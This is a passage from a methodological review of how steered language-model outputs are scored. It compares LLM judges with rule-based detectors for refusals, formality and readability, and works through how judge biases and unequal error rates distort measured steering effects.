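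Scores from different papers are hard to compare for other reasons too. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used GPT-4o, and *Steerable by Design* used the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrote the fluency rubric so that a response cut off mid-sentence loses no points. It also reports the best score over several steering strengths, which tends to overstate the result because the best of several noisy averages is partly luck. Wu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and reporting the score on the other half. They also checked their judge against human raters, but that check does not validate a different judge or a rewritten rubric.

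### Position

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect the verdict. The standard test is to repeat the comparison with the responses swapped. A judge with a strong position bias will pick the response in the same position both times, even though it is now a different response.

The bias is much weaker in recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026. To separate bias from random variation, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the responses changed an additional 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for any of the newer judges.

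*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports less reassuring results for eight judges (four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2) on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs. The smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, and the MiniMax judges changed 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts (the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was -0.957), but all eight showed some bias.

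The same judge can also show little position bias on one task and much more on another. When Norman and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot conversations, the favoured position won only about 54% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on news summaries and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of these, it picked the second summary in both orders. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, leaned towards the first response instead, for every language and criterion. A correction designed for one judge or task may therefore worsen results for another.

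The order of the answers seems to matter most when the judge has little other basis for choosing between them. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers left their verdict unchanged, and on 47% to 51%, about chance, where the swap changed it. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt flipped the verdict 30% of the time when the model gave it a probability below 0.6, and 3% of the time when the probability was above 0.9.

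All eight of these models had a position bias, even those built on a language model that showed almost none as an ordinary judge. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell whether the extra training, the missing explanation or the way of reading the verdict caused the bias. Their results and those of Villuri and colleagues are reasons to retest for position bias whenever a judge stops writing out its answer.

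Having the judge compare two responses in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias from the average. Scoring one response at a time, as in AxBench, avoids this bias, although the order of the answer options can still matter. *Genesis Steering* always lists "refusal" first, so any bias toward the first option would inflate the number of refusals.

### Length and tone

Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge that relies on length will often be right. To expose a bias toward length, a test has to add words without adding content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions, and complete answers with truncated ones. Three of the judges favoured the padded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured them, at -0.12, but still picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the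 time.

Newer judges may overcorrect for padding. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it and often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. Most earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding would look perfectly accurate. In an audit by Yang and colleagues that used the same generic sentence or phrase as padding, the bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

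Norman and colleagues describe verbosity bias as small, because the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. This is weaker evidence than the padding tests because the answers also varied in quality. In *PRIMEAPE*, which includes several older and smaller judges, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where people saw a tie and the judge did not.

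Judges' sensitivity to tone remains a problem. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the rewrites affected the 2026 judges' scores at least as much as the older judges' scores. Invented citations also affected the 2026 judges' scores. Some of the effect of tone may be legitimate, since an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear. Still, when someone steers a model's tone and then uses a judge to measure another quality, the change in tone may affect the score.

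A detailed rubric can help a judge score text much better. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither a length bias nor a bias towards a judge's own model family when judges graded exam answers against a rubric. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. But most of the benefit came from the official answer inside the rubric, and there is no official answer for how formal a text should sound.

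### Familiar text and the judge's own text

Perplexity combines a language model's probabilities for the tokens of a text into one number, which is low when the text is close to what the model might have written. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave higher ratings to news summaries with low perplexity. The summaries it rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those that human experts rated 5.

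Later work suggests that familiarity only partly explains a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of just -0.3 to -0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity between two answers. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Judges tend to favour their own outputs, and familiarity doesn't fully explain this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that were highly familiar to the judge, using a ratio above 1 to indicate self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for health questions, where the effect was negligible. For programming, it rose to 1.88 on outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

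A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, therefore compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges, and hiding the models' names made almost no difference. *Genesis Steering* uses a judge from another model family, which avoids the most direct form of this bias. Familiarity could still affect the scores, since strong steering makes a text less like anything a model would normally write.

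### When separate qualities run together

People who like one thing about a text tend to rate it higher on everything else, which psychologists call the halo effect. An LLM judge that writes several scores in one answer has an additional reason to do this, because the earlier scores are part of its input when it computes each new one. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate four qualities of each summary in one answer, its scores for coherence and for consistency with the source had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters.

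The raw correlation overstates the halo effect, because a good text is often good in several ways. Sunkavalli statistically removed the part of the correlation that comes from this and compared LLM judges with trained human raters on two sets of essays. On the first set, the remaining correlation had a median of 0.19 across the LLM judges and was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, the median was 0.37 for the judges, and the human raters had correlations of 0.53 and 0.59. The halo effect in these newer judges is thus no larger than in people, and usually smaller.

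Scoring each quality with a separate prompt is still safer. Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that covered both the instruction and the concept, and the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scores each AxBench quality in its own call so that one rating cannot influence another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests.

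*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges whose verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt, even when the response is identical. Adding a formality question to a toxicity prompt could therefore change the toxicity scores.

### Wording and definitions

Two rubrics that mean the same thing often produce different scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes verdicts that vary systematically with the wording. The answer format also has an effect. When Villuri and colleagues changed the verdict labels from X and Y to 1 and 2, one judge opened with a verdict on 68% of pairs, up from 51%. When Stureborg and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 100, their judges gave many 90s and 95s but hardly any scores below 60. Stronger judges seem to vary less from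 prompt to prompt, as Yang and colleagues found on LLMBar.

A judge's verdicts may also change too little when its prompt changes. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a definition of "unsafe" and then changed it. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Removing the original definition barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges relied on a built-in notion of safety rather than the definition in the prompt.

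The judges could in principle follow instructions, since most easily applied an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the prompts into class 1 and class 2 by the same criteria, more than twice as many verdicts changed, though still fewer than the new definitions required. The word "unsafe" itself seems to make the judges apply a standard they learned in training.

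Safety may be an extreme case because developers train models on it so heavily. But a researcher who wants to measure formality as Heylighen and Dewaele define it, as independence from context, could easily get scores for politeness instead. Agreement with human labels would not reveal this if the labels fit the judge's own definition. Changing the definition given to the judge and checking whether the scores change accordingly is a more direct test.

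### Shared errors and juries

Judges also make mistakes when their own answer to the question is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

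Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that when two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 55 | 78 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 5 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 83 |

The judge gives credit for wrong answers that match its own and none for right answers to questions it got wrong. As a result, it overestimates the weaker model's accuracy and underestimates the stronger model's. The 60% is realistic, since it is the average Kim and colleagues found across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In steering research, this matters mainly when the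 judge decides whether an answer is correct, and much less when it rates properties such as formality.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of a jury, which takes the majority verdict of several judges or of several runs of one judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues use a formula that allows for correlated errors, and with a correlation of 0.7, the same majority would be right only 80.5% of the time.

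On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one judge had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. With the smallest Qwen3, going from one run to three and then five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 47.5% and 48.2%. This small increase is weak evidence that correlation limits the gains from voting, because voting isn't expected to help a judge that is wrong more often than right. Better evidence comes from the formula's predictions of jury accuracy on LLMBar, which were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when it assumed independence and 0.8 points when it allowed for correlation.

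Juries of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict. This fits the findings of Kim and colleagues. Lukassen and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the same prompts caused errors in both their 2026 LLM judges and the typed decision models. A mixed jury can still cancel out opposite biases, such as when one judge overrates padded text and another underrates it, but it will not correct a mistake that all its members make.

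Letting judges debate looked more promising. When Yang and colleagues paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger model, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. However, whenever the program could not find a verdict in a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for response A. Accuracy could therefore rise because the program found the verdict in a later answer, even if the judge's verdict had not changed. The program did not record how often this happened, so the gain from the debate itself is unknown.

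## What the two kinds report on the same texts

When a rule and a learned evaluator score the same responses differently, human labels can help show which one is wrong. Two recent studies of refusals collected such labels. Other comparisons did not, so they show only how much the two evaluators disagree.

### Refusals with human labels

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 language models to design toxin-like proteins and collected about 20,000 responses. To choose a way to count refusals, they drew 200 responses from across the models and had two people label each as a refusal or as compliance. The two agreed on 90.5% of the labels (a kappa of 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant responses.

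Quan and colleagues then tested three detectors against these labels. The first was a list of 31 refusal phrases from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The second was GPT-4o, prompted without examples. The third was the SORRY-Bench judge, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human labels of refusals. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Detector | Refusals found, of 94 | False alarms, of 106 | Total reported | Accuracy | Kappa |
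|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 53 | 4 | 57 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 86 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 87 | 13 | 100 | 90.0% | 0.80 |

Of the responses the phrase list flagged, 93.0% were refusals (its precision). But it flagged only 56.4% of all the refusals (its recall), missing 41, mostly ones in which the model declined indirectly. Someone relying on the list would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5%, when the true rate was 47%.

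Quan and colleagues write that the phrase list had the highest precision of the three evaluators, but their own table gives GPT-4o 97.7%. GPT-4o had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the list, while the fine-tuned judge had three times as many false alarms as the list. The judge's total of 100 is close to the true total of 94 partly because its 13 false alarms offset its 7 misses. Quan and colleagues still chose the judge because it agreed with the human labels about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, and it was much cheaper to run than GPT-4o.

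The sample is large enough to show that the phrase list misses a lot. Its true recall on such responses is probably between 46% and 66%. The two learned detectors differ by only eight responses out of 200, which could be luck.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap. They collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs. Three of the researchers labelled every response. WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched their labels on 96.3% of the responses (kappa 0.93), and phrase matching did so on 90.0% (kappa 0.80).

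Both figures leave out the 49 responses on which the three people disagreed. Over all responses, WildGuard agreed with the majority label 89.5% of the time, which implies it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed ones. The size of its advantage over phrase matching also depends on whose labels are treated as correct.

| Agreement over all responses | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
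|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Phrase matching | 87.6% | 84.1% | 86.9% |

The classifier is hardly better than the phrases when scored against the first annotator's labels, but almost 11 points better when scored against the second's. The second annotator agreed with each of the other two on 89.7% of the responses, while those two agreed with each other on 95.3%.

In one disputed response, the model answered a question about where to take a friend for dinner by asking what food the friend liked. In another, it answered a question about bed bugs by saying that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered some general information. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. Whether they are depends on the definition, and a researcher who wants to count only outright refusals would get too high a rate from WildGuard.

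The reason isn't clear, but phrase matching most likely did so much better on XSTest than on the protein requests because the models worded their refusals differently. Quan and colleagues pooled 32 models, many of them recent, and the phrase list was poor at catching indirect refusals.

Steering can change the wording too. In one example from Joad and colleagues, a user asks for a way "to do this without getting punished". The unsteered model asks what "this" refers to, and the steered model replies that it cannot suggest harmful or unethical acts. A phrase list would count one new refusal, while WildGuard might well count both replies as refusals and so report no change.

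### Refusals without human labels

In a much larger comparison, the *Genesis Steering* experiments used both a judge and a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to score 28,400 responses to harmless requests. The pattern matched explicit phrases such as an apology or "I must decline". It labelled 34.4% of the responses as refusals, while the judge labelled 46.3%. The two agreed on 85.2% of responses, with a kappa of 0.70.

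These three percentages are enough to work out where the disagreements lie.

| | Pattern: refusal | Pattern: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 33.0% | 13.3% |
| Judge: no refusal | 1.4% | 52.3% |

In about nine in ten disagreements, only the judge labelled the response a refusal. This is consistent with the pattern missing indirect refusals, as the phrase list did for Quan and colleagues. But the judge was also prompted to count responses that deflect or moralize, which the pattern was not written to match. Some of the gap therefore comes from different definitions of refusal, and how much cannot be determined without human labels.

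The judge also has the advantage of labeling off-topic text and gibberish separately. If a researcher treats every response without a refusal phrase as compliance, broken text will count as a helpful answer. In *Genesis Steering*, the judge labeled 11.7% of the responses to harmful requests as something other than refusal, and about one in seven of those was off-topic or gibberish.

Learned evaluators can also disagree with each other. On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the same judge labelled 10.0% as compliant, and a classifier from HarmBench labelled 11.5% as harmful. They agreed on 94.9% of the responses, compared with 85.2% for the pattern, but the kappa was only 0.74 because both evaluators labelled most responses negative, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Of the responses that at least one flagged, both flagged only about 62%. The definitions differ here too, since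 a model can comply with a harmful request without writing anything dangerous.

### An audit with almost no false positives

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report a result that seems to favour keyword detectors. They studied questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, and steered models towards or away from pointing out the problem. Their first detector searched the output for words like "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution". They audited 4,500 records, and of the 751 where the detector had flagged a change in behaviour, only 4 (about 0.5%) were false positives.

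A low rate is plausible for this task because a model that notices an impossible calculation is likely to use one of a few standard terms, whereas it could turn down a request for medical advice in many ways. The audit is decent evidence that the changes found by keyword matching were usually real, at least by the audit's standard.

The audit recorded false positives but not missed cases, so it gives no estimate of sensitivity, the share of true cases that were caught. It covered only the outputs steered in the intended direction, not the control outputs steered in a random direction, so it cannot show whether the error rate was the same in both groups. A language model helped assign the labels in batches, and one of the researchers reviewed the uncertain cases.

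Du and Hu later relabelled outputs under stricter rules and found several kinds of error in the keyword labels. Keyword matching had counted the model as recognising the problem when it gave a normal answer and then added an irrelevant warning, such as "The result is 20" followed by a remark about an indexing error. Other outputs were garbled text that happened to contain the right words.

For Mistral-7B on factual questions, the measured effect of strong steering dropped from 34 percentage points to 4 once garbled outputs no longer counted. The original audit had recorded no false positives for that model and dataset. Of the 24 effects that Du and Hu rechecked, 17 shrank, 5 grew, one stayed the same and one became impossible to measure.

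The relabelling also showed that, on programming questions, the keywords often missed answers that named the error, such as "raises TypeError". In one test, the number of unsteered Mistral-7B responses counted as recognising the problem rose from 14 to 27. If the 27 include all of the original 14, the keywords had found only about half of the 27, close to the phrase list's 56.4% recall on the protein requests. The new labels relied on a language model, so they are imperfect too, but errors like these are easy to confirm by reading the outputs.

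### The direction of change in rewritten texts

For graded properties such as difficulty, one can test whether an evaluator gets the direction of a change right. Chang and colleagues did this as a secondary check on their four formulas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B an original text and a rewrite in random order, and asked which was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal. They then compared its answers with the direction each formula's score had moved.

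| Property | Formula | Question to the judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Which is harder to read? | 73.2% |
| Vocabulary diversity | MTLD | Which uses more diverse language? | 67.0% |
| Length | Word count | Which is more verbose? | 84.1% |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score | Which is more formal? | 73.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the judge and the formulas do respond to some of the same changes. But the figures don't show which was wrong when they disagreed. If the formula is right with probability $p$ and the judge with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

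$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

An agreement of 73% could mean that the formula is always right and the judge is right 73% of the time, or the other way round. If their errors are independent, it could also mean that each is right about 84% of the time. If they often make the same mistakes, for instance because both treat long words as difficult, both could be less accurate than that.

Length is the easiest case to interpret, because a word count is rarely wrong about which text is longer. The judge disagreed with the word count on about 16% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements are probably the judge's mistakes, since an 8-billion-parameter model is not good at estimating the lengths of long texts. But the judge was asked about verbosity, and a rewrite can be longer because it contains more detail without being more verbose, so the judge may have been right about verbosity in some of these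 cases.

Small changes also cause disagreement. A formula registers a change even when the rewrite has one extra word, whereas the judge could answer "Tie". Each request in the main test asked for changes to only three of the four properties, so the fourth often didn't need to change much. Ties also make the percentages harder to interpret, because Chang and colleagues calculated them from Kendall's tau as $(\tau + 1)/2$, which equals the share of matching answers only if there are no ties.

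The judge was also weak for this purpose. It was the same model that wrote the rewrites, and it answered all four questions in a single reply, so its answers may have influenced one another. A stronger judge would probably agree more with human readers, but not necessarily with the formulas. If the grade formula mismeasures how hard a text is to read, a better judge should disagree with it more often.

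This seems likely for reading difficulty, since an LLM judge did better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade on all five of Belem and colleagues' datasets, although those tests did not compare a text with its rewrite. For formality, Lahiri's ratings show that the formula is weak on single sentences, but not that an LLM judge would do better. The question is even harder to answer for vocabulary diversity, because a reader who calls a text "diverse" may mean its ideas or sentence structure rather than how often it repeats words.

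### Overall quality and word overlap

Steering often damages a text in ways that a score for the target property won't show, so researchers also want a measure of overall quality. The traditional rule-based method counts the words or short phrases that the output shares with a reference text written by a person.

Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan on Monday". The output "The council approved the plan on Monday" shares six of its seven words with the reference but says the opposite. "Councillors voted the proposal down at the start of the week" means almost the same as the reference but shares only the word "the". A rule-based metric that counts shared words therefore scores the first output higher. A learned metric compares numerical representations of the texts, or predicts the rating a person would give, so it can give the paraphrase a high score, but it can also give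 a high score to an output with one wrong verb. Machine translation researchers have largely moved to learned metrics because word overlap handles paraphrases badly.

Word overlap is a particularly poor way to evaluate steered text. If the reference is casual and the aim is to make the output formal, successful steering will replace many of the words the two texts shared, so the overlap score will fall even if the quality is unchanged. A learned metric that compares the output with the same reference may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

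### Which properties suit which kind

Rules are the better choice for checking length, required words, valid JSON and other matters of form, because an LLM judge can at best match a program on these. Rules are also better for measuring vocabulary diversity if the researcher means word repetition. Mathematical answers with a single correct value are similar, though checking them raises other problems.

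A good learned evaluator usually matches human labels of refusals more closely than a phrase list does, because people recognise a refusal from what the response does, and no list covers every way of declining. A phrase list is still useful when refusals use a narrow vocabulary, or for quickly finding some clear examples. It usually undercounts refusals, but it can also overcount them, since a helpful answer can contain an apology.

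Reading difficulty and overall quality depend on meaning and on the reader, which also favours learned evaluators. For formality, the choice of evaluator depends on the definition. A judge tested against the intended readers is the natural choice for claims that they will find a text more formal, but the Heylighen-Dewaele formula is closer to the intended property if "more formal" means less dependent on context.

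LLM judges also miss things, especially when the property being measured isn't visible in ordinary language. Quan and colleagues used specialised programs to check whether the protein sequences in the responses looked biologically plausible and toxic. The best LLM judge they tried detected only 17.5% of the sequences the programs flagged. Counting refusals did not help much either, because among the ten models that never refused, the share of responses with a flagged sequence ranged from 0% to 24.4%. The range was mostly due to some models being much better than others at writing plausible proteins.

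## How evaluator error distorts a steering comparison

A steering experiment measures the difference between two arms, so an evaluator can misjudge many individual texts and still get the effect roughly right. Mistakes that are equally common in both arms make the measured effect too small. When mistakes are more common in one arm, the measured effect can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and a bigger experiment won't correct it.

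### The measured rate

Take a yes-or-no property such as refusal, and let $p$ be the true share of outputs that have it. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the evaluator correctly flags a share Se of those outputs and wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the rest. The measured rate $m$ includes both groups:

$$m = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support chatbot. A judge labels each reply as resolving the customer's problem or not, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If 63 of every 100 replies resolve the problem, the judge correctly labels an average of 56.7 of them as resolving it, and mislabels an average of 1.85 of the other 37 as doing so. The measured rate is therefore 58.55%, about 4.5 points too low.

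### Equal error rates shrink the effect

Collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives

$$m = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,p$$

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the first term cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other:

$$m_1 - m_0 = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The multiplier is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. For the chatbot judge it is 0.85, so if the true rate rises from 63% to 65%, the measured rate rises by 1.7 points instead of 2.

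The refusal detectors that Quan and colleagues compared with human labels differ a lot in this respect. The table gives the multipliers calculated from their counts.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Multiplier | A 10-point change appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 8.7 points |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 8.0 points |

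Two papers could study the same steering method and report different effects, 5.3 and 8.7 points, only because they used different detectors. Shrinkage also makes an effect harder to detect. When the true refusal rate is near 47%, as it was in that sample, a study that uses the phrase list needs about three times as many outputs to detect the same change as a study with perfect labels.

Otherwise this kind of error is fairly harmless. It can't turn an increase into a decrease unless the evaluator is worse than guessing, and it can't produce an effect where there is none. It also preserves the ranking of several steering methods, as long as the error rates are the same for all of them.

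### Unequal error rates add a bias

If the error rates differ between the arms, the difference has extra terms. With the subscript 1 for the treated arm and 0 for the other,

$$m_1 - m_0 = (\text{Se}_0+\text{Sp}_0-1)(p_1-p_0) + (\text{Se}_1-\text{Se}_0)\,p_1 - (\text{Sp}_1-\text{Sp}_0)(1-p_1)$$

The first term is the shrunken true effect. The other two terms are bias from differential error and don't depend on whether the treatment worked.

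In Schultzberg's example, a new version of the chatbot really is better, but the judge recognizes good replies slightly less often when they are written in the new version's style.

| Per 100 replies | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Really resolve the problem | 63 | 65 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Good replies flagged | 56.70 | 56.55 |
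| Other replies flagged | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| Measured rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The true effect is +2 points, but the measured effect is −0.25. This is the sum of the shrunken effect, 0.85 × 2 = 1.70 points, and the bias, −0.03 × 65 = −1.95 points. In this example, any loss of sensitivity greater than about 2.6 points would reverse the sign. Few validation studies are large enough to detect a loss that small.

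The bias matters most for small effects, because it does not shrink with them. If the new version had improved from 45% to 65%, the same loss of sensitivity would have reduced the measured effect from 17 points to about 15, which would still have led to the right conclusion.

Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 replies per arm, the 95% interval around the measured −0.25 extends about 4.3 points in each direction, so it includes the true +2. With a million, it extends only 0.14 points, and researchers would conclude with great confidence that the new version is worse. Schultzberg also considers a true improvement of 1.6 points from a starting rate of 60%. With 1,000 replies per arm and the same loss of sensitivity, the measured effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time, compared with about 27% from sampling noise alone.

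Knowing that the error rates are similar is not enough either. If a researcher knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the arms, then according to Schultzberg, the measured effect of −0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Whether sensitivity or specificity matters more depends on how common the property is in the treated arm.

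| True rate in the treated arm | Bias if sensitivity falls by 3 points | Bias if specificity falls by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.15 points | +2.85 points |
| 50% | −1.50 points | +1.50 points |
| 95% | −2.85 points | +0.15 points |

False alarms are therefore the main concern when a researcher steers a model away from something rare, such as toxic output, while misses are the main concern when the researcher steers it towards something that nearly every output ends up having.

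The same reasoning applies to scores on a scale, such as a reading grade or a 0-to-2 rating for fluency. The measured effect is the true effect plus the difference between the evaluator's average errors in the two arms. A judge that is half a point too harsh on every text therefore leaves the measured effect unchanged. Lukassen and colleagues found that the scores of several recent judges depend on tone, which can distort the measured effect considerably if steering makes the text more cheerful.

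### What a pooled accuracy figure hides

Researchers often justify an evaluator with a single accuracy figure from a mixed sample of outputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), for example, uses Llama 3.3 70B to label steered outputs and reports that the model's labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time.

An evaluator that is 94% accurate over two arms of 100 outputs each makes 12 mistakes. If all 12 are false positives in the steered arm, the measured effect is 12 percentage points too high, but if six false positives fall in each arm, they cancel. Real errors are usually closer to the second case, but it's impossible to tell how close from the accuracy alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly describes comparing two models as more fragile than scoring one, because the assumptions behind a correction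 may hold for one model and fail for the other.

Breaking an evaluator's accuracy down by label can reveal a problem. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the researchers checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's formality judgments on 100 outputs. They agreed with 99% of its "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" labels.

If those percentages held in both arms, and steering raised the share of texts labelled informal from 10% to 60%, the true share would have risen from about 6% to 33%. The measured effect would be 50 percentage points, when the real effect was about 27. The percentages probably wouldn't hold in both arms, though, because the share of "informal" labels that are correct normally rises as informal texts become more common. The example is therefore a reason for caution about the judge's formality labels, not an estimate of the bias in any particular result. The paper concludes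 that its checks justify using the judge throughout, which seems too generous for a comparison of formality.

### Crayton's study of invented entities

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tests the problem most directly, using algebra that epidemiologists have used since the 1950s. Crayton asked six language models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Each question appeared under six prompt conditions, some of which pressed the model to answer. The outcome was whether the response made an unsupported claim about the invented entity.

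The automatic scorer was a mixture of rules and an LLM judge. Rules labelled the clear cases, and the ambiguous ones went to DeepSeek V4 Pro. To check the scorer, Crayton had another language model, Mistral Large 3, label 288 of the responses, 48 from each condition. Taking those labels as correct, the scorer had 120 true positives, 18 false positives and 4 false negatives. That gives an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.)

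Broken down by condition, the errors were much less even.

| Prompt condition | False positives | False negatives | Net error in the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 0 of 27 | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 3 of 10 | −4.2 points |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 0 of 23 | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 1 of 16 | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 0 of 20 | +10.4 points |
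| Authority | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 0 of 28 | +2.1 points |

This changes the difference between the first and second rows. Unsupported claims were 54.2 points more common under "Spontaneous" than under "Soft cue" by the automatic labels, but only 35.4 points more common by Mistral's labels.

These counts are small, and the differences between the false-positive rates could be due to chance. Crayton's test of whether all six rates are equal gives a p-value of 0.105, and even the largest gap between two conditions is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On this evidence alone, it would be reasonable to call the unevenness no more than suggestive.

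Crayton therefore ran a second, more convincing check on matched cases. It used 300 model-question pairs, with four follow-up prompts for each. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider its answer. The "certainty-only" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The "confidence" prompt did the same, but also stated that the entity exists and asked for an answer without hedging. The last prompt told the model to assume that the entity exists and answer directly. Mistral and a second rater, MiniMax M3, labelled all 1,200 responses. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals for Mistral's labels.

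| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus assumed existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

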